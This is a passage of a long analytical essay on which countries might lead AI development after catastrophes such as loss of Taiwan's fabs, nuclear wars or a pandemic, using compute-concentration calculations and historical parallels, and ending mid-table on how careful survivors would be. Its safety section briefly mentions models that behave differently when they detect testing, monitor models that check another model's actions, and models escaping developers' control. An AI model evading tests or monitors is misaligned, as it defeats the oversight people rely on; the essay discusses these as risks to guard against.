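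The Emirates also have some experience developing AI models, including Jais and K2 Think (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). K2 Think's developers adapted its first version from a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, which showed useful skill but not the ability to train a frontier model. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, and the Emirati company G42 might have trouble replacing their staff.

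Outside the Emirates, most of the Gulf's larger projects are years away. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) cites a forecast by the credit-rating agency S&P that the two countries will add 2 to 3 gigawatts of data centre power by 2030, less than 2% of the world total. The first full gigawatt at Stargate UAE should take about three more years.

Food is a greater weakness. The Emirates import most of what they eat and rely on desalination for drinking water. They could use oil money to outbid poorer countries for food, but only if someone was still willing to export it and ships could reach the Gulf. In a severe nuclear winter, the Emirates might be much worse off than New Zealand, despite Abu Dhabi's AI processors, because New Zealand produces its own food.

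India has a better balance of assets, with many AI researchers, a large chip-design workforce and nuclear weapons to deter an invader. In the crop simulations, it kept a far larger share of its food production than China did. Google has also announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. But India has 1.4 billion people to feed, and its nuclear-armed neighbours could draw it into a war.

Malaysia and Singapore have foreign-owned data centres and useful parts of the chip supply chain. Malaysia packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips, and Micron is building a plant in Singapore to package high-bandwidth memory. Neither country can make leading-edge logic dies, and Singapore imports more than 90% of its food.

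### How a spared country could lead

If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, countries outside the United States and China would have about 9 million of them in case C. Stargate UAE's first phase would account for about 3% of those 9 million, and a completed one-gigawatt cluster for about 14%. The first phase would exceed America's working total only if less than 0.7% of American processors still ran. One surviving American campus the size of Colossus 2 would have over four times as many processors as the first phase, so the Emirati lead could end as soon as that campus regained power.

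The Emirates could use that time to recruit. Researchers tend to go where there are colleagues and processors, so a powered cluster would be a good reason to move to Abu Dhabi. Australia has other attractions, including English, plentiful food and established offices of American technology companies. Amazon has offered some of Anthropic's Claude models from data centres in Sydney and Melbourne since 2025, so copies of closed weights are presumably already in Australia. Amazon controls them, and the Australian government would need its help to use them.

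Australia could gain more from trading for chips than from trying to make them. In case B, Taiwan's fabs would be undamaged, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and most of its food. Australia could feed 85 million foreigners even in the worst case, and Taiwan has 23 million people. Australia is also one of Taiwan's main suppliers of natural gas. Australia could offer grain and gas in return for processors and use them to build a frontier cluster. This is speculative, because ships would have to keep sailing and China would probably bid for the same chips.

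Neighbouring countries could also pool their resources. An Asian group might use Australian food and gas, Malaysian chip packaging and Indian engineers, although it would still need chip dies from Taiwan or another leading-edge producer. In South America, Brazil could offer electricity and a large market, and Argentina has engineers who built a research reactor for Australia. Moving processors to one site would usually be better than linking distant sites, because large training runs need very fast connections.

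In case D, Australia could keep its power stations and data centres fully staffed behind closed borders. But it has so few processors that it could overtake the United States only if the United States lost the use of nearly all of its own. An American developer might gain more by sending healthy engineers to Australia early and having them run its American servers remotely.

### What could get in the way

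Australia's alliance with the United States makes it a possible target. Pine Gap, a joint base near Alice Springs, uses satellites to help detect missile launches. It is about 2,000 kilometres from Sydney, so a bomb on the base would not damage the city. But the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion 400 kilometres above Pine Gap would reach about 2,200 kilometres, far enough to include Sydney. Boyd and Wilson warn of such an attack. The pulse would be weaker at that distance, but it might still damage the grid that Sydney's data centres use. New Zealand has fewer obvious targets but would be a much weaker centre for AI.

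A government might also have better uses for the resources. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 110 megawatts, about 2% of New Zealand's average electricity output. If the grid was intact and the smelter had closed, the cluster could run without taking power from hospitals. But after an electromagnetic pulse, it would compete with hospitals and water pumps for electricity. Even with mass unemployment, the country might not have enough electricians and mechanics to run both a data centre and a milk-powder plant.

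A stronger surviving country could try to seize the hardware. Boyd and Wilson include invaders among Australia's dangers, along with refugees. Distance would help, since an attacker would need ships, fuel and troops it might want at home. Australia's armed forces are much stronger than New Zealand's, and Iceland has no army. But a surviving nuclear power could demand access to a cluster and threaten to destroy it, without landing soldiers. Of the countries considered here, only India could threaten nuclear retaliation.

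## Whether one leader or several would remain

If a catastrophe devastated the leading country, another would not necessarily take its place. A war between the United States and China might leave most of the working processors spread among half a dozen middle-sized countries, none far ahead of the rest. If a war spared China, however, China might eventually hold nearly all of them.

### A measure of concentration

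Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. The same sum works for countries and compute:

*H* = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each *s* is one actor's share of the world's usable compute, meaning processors that work, have power and are under that actor's control. *H* is 1 if one actor has everything and 1/*n* if *n* actors have equal shares. It cannot exceed the largest share, so a value above 0.5 means one actor holds more than half. Albert Hirschman used the square root of this sum to study trade patterns in 1945, and Orris Herfindahl applied the sum to the American steel industry in 1950, according to ProMarket (2024). Political scientists have a related index for states, and *Measuring the concentration of military power in the international geopolitical system* (Bunyavejchewin, Thavornyutikarn and colleagues, 2024) applies it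 to armed forces.

Epoch AI's cluster shares for May 2025 were about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, which gives an *H* of about 0.60. If the United States lost 80% of its stock, with China's and the others' unchanged, the shares would become 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, and *H* would fall to 0.34. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classifies a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 points, which is 0.18 on this scale.

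The next table starts from the newer estimate of 72 units for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for the rest of the world. For simplicity, it assumes that six countries hold those 18 units equally. All the losses are illustrative. Case B uses the loss from the earlier example, in which half of America's processors survive and a fifth of those have power at first.

| Case | Assumed loss of usable compute | Units left: US, China, others | *H* if the six others act separately | *H* if they act as one |
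|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Taiwan's fabs stop | None at first | 72, 10, 18 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| B. US-Russia nuclear war | US 90% | 7, 10, 18 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| C. US-China nuclear war | US and China 95% each | 4, 0.5, 18 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| D. Pandemic, equal losses | Everyone 40% | 43, 6, 11 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| D. Pandemic, worse in the US | US 60%, everyone else 30% | 29, 7, 13 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Greater destruction does not always reduce concentration. In case B, with the six others separate, *H* falls from 0.35 if the United States loses half of its compute to 0.20 if it loses 80% and 0.17 if it loses 90%. If it loses everything, *H* rises to 0.20, because China then has more than a third of what is left. The uncertainty about China's starting share matters less. If China started with 5 units instead of 10, *H* in case B would be 0.14, and with 15 it would be 0.20.

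In case C, the result depends mostly on politics. With the same processors, it is 0.14 if the six countries compete and 0.69 if they form a union.

Treating the United States as a single actor is also an assumption. If five equal companies held its 72 units and no government could direct them, *H* in case A would be only 0.12. If the catastrophe came later, there might be fewer independent developers, because the top laboratories may capture a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The balance between countries might change less. In a scenario by Europe 2031, China has 15% of compute by 2031, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States and gives an *H* of about 0.51.

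A low *H* also doesn't rule out frontier work. If 100 units are 50 million H100-equivalents, each of the six countries has 1.5 million, or 15 times the cluster needed to train a model like Grok 4 in five months. But most of these countries would lack the staff, and their processors would be spread over many sites.

### What could put one country ahead

Economies of scale have already left chipmaking with very few suppliers. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. A poorer world would buy fewer chips and might support only one advanced chip industry. The government of the country where it was based could then choose who got processors.

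The same advantage could go to a country that coped better with a shortage. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and people from chip-using industries simulated a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. They found no good short-term way to deal with the resulting chip shortage. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips have an advantage in strategic competition.

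Money could also widen a lead. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. In cases A and D, American developers might be able to outbid everyone else for scarce hardware if their customers kept paying.

A more radical possibility is that AI makes growth feed on itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a future in which AI and robots can do nearly all human work, so that an economy can turn its output into more workers. It represents a country's output with the formula

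*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting output, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so the larger economy grows faster. Suppose *k* is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After five years they have 4 and 1.3, and after eight they have 10 and 1.7. The larger country has gone from twice the size of the smaller one to six times, without taking anything from it. The formula gives an infinite output in the tenth year, so it can only describe a limited period.

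Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow together. A country that produced a quarter of the world's output could not outgrow the rest if they formed a trading bloc. It would need to produce more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% of world output if AI raised its share as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's.

A war that ruined China's rivals would not by itself give China more than half of world output. China produces about 17% of world output at market exchange rates. If the United States and Europe each lost 80% of their output and no other country lost any, China's share would rise to only about 27%. To pass half, it would need allies or several years of faster growth than everyone else.

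Other countries could also copy the leader's inventions. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection and tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a well-coordinated effort to stop the copying. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the secrets. On that view, even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of months or years and nobody attacked or embargoed it. A spared country with a large data centre might fit that description, but it would still need to get chips and factories from somewhere.

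Conquest and union could concentrate compute much sooner. If China took over two of the six other countries in case B, its share of usable compute would rise from 28% to 45%, and *H* from 0.17 to 0.28. A voluntary union of the same three countries would have the same effect. Governments do consider union in emergencies. In June 1940, fear of Germany led the British cabinet to offer to merge Britain and France into one state with a common citizenship. The French cabinet did not accept, and France asked for an armistice the next day.

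### What could keep several countries in the race

Many countries would still have copies of good open-weight models, so no survivor could gain a lead just by keeping its models secret. Broken communications would add independent actors, because local managers or host governments would take over data centres that their owners could no longer reach. Governors and regional commanders might do the same inside a damaged country. Splitting America's 72 units among five regional authorities would lower *H* as much as splitting them among five companies.

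The effect of broken trade is harder to predict. No country can currently make the most advanced AI chips alone, so a collapse of trade would hold back even the strongest survivor. But it would cut small countries off from new chips and new methods. They might keep up for a few years with what they had, then fall behind a larger country that could rebuild more of the supply chain by itself.

Continued trade could keep production spread across several countries even if one were far ahead in AI. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems instructing workers in German factories. The new machines, including robots that could build more robots, would then be in Germany.

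Any nuclear weapons a weaker country still had would protect it from conquest. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that a country that won the AI race would not rule the world as long as others could still retaliate against an attack. They doubt that advanced AI could easily disarm a rival, because nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not networked, and submarines are hard to hear through moving seawater. A frightened government could also let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically if its leaders die, though either step would make an accidental war more likely.

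This protection is limited because nuclear threats are credible only when a country's survival is at stake. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect an AI leader to win conventional wars elsewhere. In case B, a crippled United States could probably deter an invasion with a few missile submarines, but it could not use them to make China share its chips.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects even the protection from invasion to weaken by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so an attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. The leader could also afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to find submarines and mobile launchers, and could then strike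 first with little fear of retaliation.

Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI made this work free, costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require manufacturing costs to drop by two-thirds or more. Pimpale argues that many parts are expensive mainly because of engineering and testing. A star tracker, which detects which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

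His argument is about countries with intact industries. After a nuclear war, a country short of electricity and electronics would take much longer to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Existing submarines would therefore probably prevent conquest in the first years. They would be less reliable in later decades, when their crews and spare parts might also be running out.

### What happened after 1945

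The Second World War left one country, the United States, far ahead in industry. A sociologist's blog post, *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), quotes a book by McNally that puts American manufacturing at half of world output by the end of the war. By the same account, the American economy in 1939 had been half the size of the European, Japanese and Soviet economies combined. The estimate for the end of the war is second-hand, but Time magazine gave a similar one for the non-communist world. It put the United States and Canada's share of industrial output there at 39% in 1938 and 47% some years after the war, with most of the gain coming from Western Europe's share.

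Other places that escaped the fighting gained much less. Latin America's industrial output rose by 224%, but its share only went from 3.9% to 4%. The United States gained more because war orders expanded an industrial base that was already huge. Australia or Brazil could similarly escape a nuclear war and still have a small share of the world's compute.

The United States also had the only atomic bombs, and some of its officials tried to give up that monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan that a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced in March 1946. A new United Nations authority would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement broke down. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes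 that the plan relied more on openness than on punishment, and therefore needed Soviet cooperation.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal at the United Nations that June, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only in the later stages. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first, destroying all existing ones within three months, and keeping the veto. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect blocked it.

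Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. By mid-1946, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published a study, *The Baruch Plan*, after the two powers agreed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. An introduction to the study expressed hope that the failure would offer lessons for the next round of talks.

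The episode gives some reason to expect bold proposals after a catastrophe. Zaidi and Dafoe think the war made people more willing to consider an international authority with powers that would normally have seemed naive to propose. But the episode also suggests that countries are unlikely to agree if one side has to reveal its secrets before the other gives up its weapons. The six countries in case C would face a similar problem if they pooled their processors, because they would have to decide where to keep them and who could switch them off.

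A lead in AI could last longer than a lead in nuclear weapons. Once a country can be sure of retaliating, extra bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, so a rival that reached the 2026 frontier in 2036 might still be far behind. The lead could also be shorter, because AI knowledge is more widely shared than bomb designs were and inspectors would find it harder to check what a data centre was doing than to detect a nuclear test. A single historical case is not enough to tell which of these differences matters more.

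### MacAskill's argument for fewer centres of power

The philosopher William MacAskill has given a limited argument for preferring one leader. He considers a civilisation that has already built advanced AI safely and then suffers a disaster that sets its technology back by at least a century. The survivors would have to develop advanced AI all over again and face the same dangers. If *p* is the chance that humanity permanently ruins its prospects in one attempt, and *q* is the chance of such a setback after surviving the first attempt, the total risk over two attempts is

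*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*

If *p* and *q* are both 10%, the possible second attempt adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk. MacAskill thinks *q* would be lower if a single, broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI and much of the world's military power, because fewer governments could then start a global war or an arms race in biological weapons.

In this example, if having one leader halved *q*, the total risk would fall by only 0.45 percentage points. A rise of half a percentage point in the chance of permanent tyranny would cancel that gain, if the two outcomes are equally bad. MacAskill himself calls a malevolent or incompetent single power "terrifying" and warns that it could permanently put the world on a terrible course. He says his argument does not settle how the world should be governed.

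One reader of a draft suggested that a world government with no foreign rivals might treat its people worse and so provoke more unrest. The same reader pointed out that if the safety problem is either solvable or unsolvable, people who had solved it once could expect to solve it again. MacAskill agreed that this makes the second attempt less dangerous than his formula implies. Another reader thought rivals might attack a country that was close to sole control of advanced AI, even if its intentions were good.

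Another difference is that he discusses setbacks after advanced AI exists, whereas cases A to D are mainly about catastrophes before transformative AI. In those cases, his argument bears only on the later question of whether the world the survivors build would be safe from another disaster. A country that led because its rivals were in ruins would also rarely be the broadly trusted coalition he has in mind.

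### The first years and the long run

Most of the forces towards several leaders act immediately, while a large lead in chips or industry takes years to build. An early count of survivors could therefore be misleading. The case B example from the comparison of the United States and China shows how quickly the picture could change. It assumes that Chinese chip output doubles every year, that America's grid recovers over four years and that nobody else gets new chips. If the six other countries lose processors at the same 9% a year, *H* develops like this:

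| Years after the war | Country with the most usable compute | Its share | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | China | 28% | 0.17 |
| 3 | United States | 44% | 0.29 |
| 5 | China | 51% | 0.37 |
| 8 | China | 90% | 0.82 |

Chinese factories that have lost their Western suppliers may struggle to keep doubling their output for eight years. But even if Chinese output stopped growing after the fifth year, China would have 73% of the world's usable compute by the eighth, about the share the United States has now. Taiwan could prevent this by selling to other countries. If the six other countries together bought six million H100-equivalents a year from the start, *H* would be only 0.23 in year eight, again assuming Chinese output stopped growing after year five. Whether case B ended with one leader would depend largely on whether Taiwan kept producing and whom it supplied.

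Case A would move more slowly, from one leader towards two. In the earlier case A example, the United States makes no chips, China makes two units in the first year and doubles its output every year, and a tenth of all processors fail each year. After five years China would have 54% of the world's usable compute and the United States 37%, and *H* would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.43. The United States might still have the better models. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI.

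A single leader would probably last longest in Case D, since the hardware survives and equal losses don't change anyone's share. The main danger to America's position would be a breakdown of government that left its data centres under separate local control.

Several leaders would probably last longest in case C, because no survivor would have both a large stock of processors and a complete chip industry. But if only one of the six countries made two units a year, or about a million H100-equivalents, it would have two-thirds of the world's usable compute after ten years, and *H* would rise from 0.14 to 0.46. South Korea would be the most obvious candidate, if the war spared both its fabs and their foreign suppliers.

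## Whether the survivors would be more careful

A careful AI developer tests each model before relying on it, watches what the model does in use, and stops if it behaves dangerously. This takes time, skilled people and processors. The leading country after a catastrophe would be careful only if its leaders wanted to be, had people who knew how, and did not expect a rival to overtake them while they waited.

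### Fear of rivals and fear of technology

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, expected catastrophes to make AI development more reckless. He argued in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that most kinds of disaster make war more likely, and that war leads governments to develop technology quickly, take risks to get it first, and distrust foreigners too much to cooperate with them.

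Tomasik's main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built the first bombs during the Second World War, and India, Pakistan and Israel all began their programmes after conflicts with their neighbours. However, he lists only countries that built a bomb or tried to, and leaves out the many that fought wars and never tried to build one.

The Soviet Union is the closest parallel, because it raced to build nuclear weapons while still rebuilding. It lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and tested its first atomic bomb four years after the war ended. From 1949, the managers of its first plutonium plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. The American plant at Hanford also released radioactive material in those years, so wartime losses were not the only reason for carelessness.

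The opposite view is that survivors of a technological disaster would fear the next one. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other in battle. Fear of retaliation was probably at least as important a reason for this as the memory of the earlier attacks.

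Tomasik takes this view seriously too. He mentions a 1954 experiment at an American summer camp, in which two hostile groups of boys began to cooperate once they faced problems that neither could solve alone. Governments also founded the United Nations because of the Second World War. He still thinks conflict usually leads to more conflict, as the First World War helped cause the Second. In 2015 he added that he had become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would reduce suffering, which is his main aim, but this doesn't affect his argument about war and AI races.

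### How survivors behave

Economists have measured how war and disaster change people, and their results don't clearly favour either view. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used surveys of American household finances from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks and held fewer shares. Recent returns had the strongest effect, especially on young people.

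Michael Callen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Afghanistan (*Violence and Risk Preference*, 2014). They asked some people, chosen at random, to recall a frightening experience, then offered everyone choices between gambles and certain payments. They used military records to see how much violence had occurred nearby. People who had been near violence and had just recalled something frightening were especially keen on certainty.

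Other studies found more risk-taking among survivors, not less. In Burundi, Maarten Voors and colleagues found that people from communities with more wartime violence took more risks in experiments. Chie Hanaoka and colleagues found that men in the parts of Japan where the 2011 earthquake shook hardest became more willing to take risks. The Japanese study is better evidence that the disaster itself changed people, because the researchers surveyed the same individuals before and after it.

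Results on cooperation are more consistent. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), by Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues, brings together nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence tended to join more community groups and behave more generously in experiments, though there were signs that they were generous mainly towards their own group. In earlier experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone, Bauer and other colleagues asked people to share rewards with members of their own community or with outsiders. Those who had experienced war in later childhood or early adulthood shared more equally, but only with members of their own community.

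Where neighbours had fought each other, the result could be different. Alessandra Cassar and colleagues found that exposure to violence in Tajikistan's civil war reduced trust within local communities. A pandemic might also damage trust. Arnstein Aassve and colleagues found that Americans were less trusting if their families had come from countries that lost more people to the 1918 flu. But the study compared few countries, long after the flu, so something else could explain the difference.

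These studies are about households and villagers, often choosing between small sums of money, so they are weak evidence about heads of government. If the findings do apply to AI, engineers within one country might share warnings more freely while their government trusted foreign rivals less. That would make each laboratory safer but the race between countries more dangerous. A stronger desire for certainty could lead a government to reject a model it didn't understand, or to rush to build one because it couldn't bear not knowing what its rival had.

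### Whether the cause matters

Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, expected people to learn narrow lessons from disasters. He points out in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that people often cite the 1918 flu when they call for better defences against pandemics, but hardly ever when they discuss nuclear weapons. Malmendier and Nagel's work fits this, since poor returns put people off the type of asset that had done badly, whether shares or bonds.

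One reader replied to Beckstead that a disaster caused by a failure to cooperate might teach countries to cooperate in general. Beckstead doubted this because failures to cooperate had contributed to many terrible wars without making countries much better at dealing with problems like climate change.

If Beckstead is right, survivors of a natural pandemic would spend more on vaccines and border controls but might treat AI as before. A pandemic that began in a laboratory could lead to strict rules for biology, and perhaps for AI models that help design viruses. After a deliberate nuclear attack, people would mainly learn to fear the attacker. In an online discussion of how AI might lead to nuclear war, one essayist thought survivors would plausibly become more cautious about technology if the catastrophe looked like an accident, but less so after a nuclear war. The essayist also thought survivors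 might create an actual world government to avoid a repeat.

Survivors would probably be most careful with AI if they blamed it for the disaster, but they would have to agree on what happened. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and its secret biological weapons programme continued to grow. If a faulty AI system helped start a nuclear war, the evidence might burn with the data centre, and each government would have reasons to blame the other instead.

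Countries can react differently even to an accident they all acknowledge. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear reactors. China suspended approvals for new reactors, then went back to building them. If even one country resumed AI development in the same way, it could put pressure on all the others to follow.

### Democracy and values after a collapse

Beckstead also worried that a catastrophe killing hundreds of millions of people could weaken open societies compared with dictatorships, especially if it struck the places where science and liberal politics were strongest. He thought a superintelligent AI would be significantly more likely to have harmful goals if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world. He admitted that he could not formally justify his overall judgement, and he still thought civilisation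 would be much more likely than not to recover.

A reader mentioned the Black Death, which killed perhaps half of Europe's people and is usually thought to have helped the surviving peasants. Labour became scarce, wages rose, and serfdom almost disappeared in parts of western Europe. Beckstead replied that the plague came long before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it can't show whether a similar disaster would interrupt that progress today.

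William MacAskill shares Beckstead's pessimism. He argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the world is more democratic than we should expect if history ran again, so if today's democracies were destroyed, the world that followed would probably have fewer of them. He also expects a post-catastrophe culture to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas, but he spends only a few sentences on this and gives little evidence for it.

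In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) finds these arguments too confident. According to his forum profile, OscarD works for Macroscopic, a funder of AI safety, and previously studied international AI races at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He is probably Oscar Delaney, whom AI Frontiers' *Oscar Delaney* describes as a researcher at that institute, but the only evidence for this is the matching name and employer.

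He considers a nuclear winter that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. Australia, New Zealand and southern South America would probably suffer least, and they are unusually democratic, so democracies might survive better than dictatorships. He also makes these points:

- Democracies and other states that share power widely tend to have better long-run economic growth, so they may be the ones that eventually industrialise again and spread.
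- If rebuilding took decades or a few centuries, people would still remember democracy and might want it back.
- Communities that cooperate may outlast the looters who do well in the first months.
- Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala.

The count of four, which he calls weak evidence, comes from an AI model's scores for 74 past civilisations. He checked only the borderline cases himself. His list of the least affected regions also came partly from AI models, although the crop and island studies support much of it. He agrees with MacAskill that the world would probably be less democratic than today, but expects values to be about as good as they are now.

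OscarD is more convincing about which societies would survive than about which would lead in AI. Australia and New Zealand might keep their elections but have few processors, and in case B the largest undamaged AI industry would be Chinese. His argument fits case C better, though even then the Gulf monarchies would have some of the best surviving hardware.

Timing is another difficulty. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, replied that bad values might only need to last until people built AGI, which could adopt those values and make them permanent. Survivors with plenty of working processors could build AGI long before a ruined democracy recovered.

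Democracy doesn't guarantee care with AI either. American voters have had little direct say over how companies train their models, while China has since 2023 required many AI services to pass a security assessment before release. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence of how carefully China would handle a model that might escape its developers' control. Still, an elected government would find it harder to hide an accident like Sverdlovsk.

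### Who would know how

A willing government would also need specialists. MacAskill writes that to make AI safer, developers can try to give a model good aims, train it to accept correction, or limit what it can do if both fail. For example, other AI systems can check its actions and alert a person if something looks wrong.

Much of this work is published, but some of the most useful knowledge comes from researchers' failed attempts. They know which training methods worked in practice, which warning signs turned out to be harmless, and how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. Few people have this experience. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, and another 500 on related work such as policy. That is roughly one technical safety specialist for every 900 AI authors and inventors in the 21 countries that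 Stanford HAI counts. The field has probably grown since then.

A rough guess is that two-thirds of the 600 work near San Francisco or in London. If an attack destroyed both cities, about 200 would be left. They would be scattered among several countries, and some would have more urgent work than AI. Colleagues who had tested models together might be unable to reach each other.

The American nuclear weapons programme shows how written records can fail to replace experienced staff. In the 2000s it needed to make more Fogbank, a secret material it had last produced around 1989, but it had kept few records of the process and most of the people who knew it had left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars trying to reproduce the material before they found that the original had depended on an impurity whose importance the earlier workers had not recognised. They did this work in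 peacetime with a large budget, which survivors of a nuclear war would not have.

AI safety researchers have one advantage over the Fogbank engineers, since much of their published work is in the training data of current models. A survivor with a good open-weight model could ask it to explain safety methods, write tests and look for dangerous behaviour in another model. That would help competent engineers who had never done such work. But they would not learn about unpublished failures this way, and a badly flawed model might give them bad advice.

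How well safety knowledge kept up with AI's abilities would depend on the type of catastrophe. In case A, nearly all the researchers would survive, and they would have more time to study existing models before anyone could build much larger ones. Beckstead considers, and mostly rejects, the hopeful argument that a disaster might set industry back further than science, leaving people better prepared for advanced AI. Case A fits this argument well. The pandemic in case D would have the opposite effect, because it would kill specialists and leave the processors intact.

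Safety checks would also use scarce hardware. If a second model reviewed everything the main model did and used a tenth as much compute, a hospital system or an army would have about 9% less for its own work. Managers who had just lost half their data centres might be tempted to switch the second model off.

### When a leader can afford to wait

Forethought argues that a country well ahead of its rivals could pause AI development or slow it down. A country with a close rival would fear being overtaken. Ideally, the leader would use the delay to find out whether its next model was safe.

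Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has presented itself as unusually concerned about safety, so a less worried developer might need an even larger lead before it would pause. This is only one company's voluntary policy, but the company changed it in peacetime, with courts, customers and researchers in place.

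A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Give the leader's own safe success a value of 1 and an AI disaster a value of 0. Suppose the chance of disaster is *d* if the leader rushes and *c* if it waits, *r* is the chance that a rival gets there first during the delay, and *v* is how much the leader would value the rival's success. Waiting is better if

(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) + *r* × *v* > 1 − *d*

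The table gives the highest acceptable value of *r* when *c* is 5%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| How the leader sees the rival's success | If rushing has a 20% chance of disaster | If rushing has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as an AI disaster (*v* = 0) | 16% | 5% |
| Half as good as its own (*v* = 0.5) | 33% | 11% |
| Nearly as good (*v* = 0.7) | 60% | 20% |

A leader that hated its rival would wait only if it was very unlikely to lose its lead. Tomasik's point about mistrust therefore matters even if the survivors are more afraid of AI, because a recent war could cancel out the patience that fear would add.

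Some catastrophes would make an existing lead last longer. If China's stock of compute grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach the present American level in about 20 months. In the earlier case A example, reaching that level would take more than five years, even if Chinese output doubled every year. America could use some of that time for safety work. But a Chinese developer might still catch up by stealing a model or finding a better training method, so America's lead in AI could end before its lead in processors does.

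A secure lead makes caution possible, but the leader may still not be cautious. The American atomic bomb project began largely because scientists feared a German bomb. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Officials had found other reasons to want the bomb, including the war with Japan and rivalry with the Soviet Union.

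Two close rivals could also agree to slow down together. Forethought suggests that the leader could promise to share power and wealth, because 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. MacAskill thinks each side could probably detect the other's cheating through spying, and would expect retaliation for its own. After a nuclear war, many of the diplomats and spies who make such agreements work might be dead. But a large data centre with its own electricity would be easier to find from space if much of the country around it was dark, provided the satellites and the people who interpret their pictures had survived.

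Leaders might also have less reason to dislike rapid change. MacAskill expects people in power to avoid a technology that could double the economy every six months, because they might lose that power. The ruler of a hungry, half-ruined country might welcome such growth. In case D, employers who had lost a tenth of their workers would immediately want AI to fill the vacant jobs, even if they faced no foreign rival.

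### How careful the main candidates would be

These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and on the assumption that each candidate is trying to build frontier models. They could change a good deal depending on who is in charge.

| Candidate | Want to be careful | Know how | Afford to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in case A | Mixed, because of the conflict with China | Yes, with nearly all its specialists alive | Yes for about three years, then less |
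| Badly damaged United States in case B | Doubtful | Partly, if enough researchers survive | Probably not |
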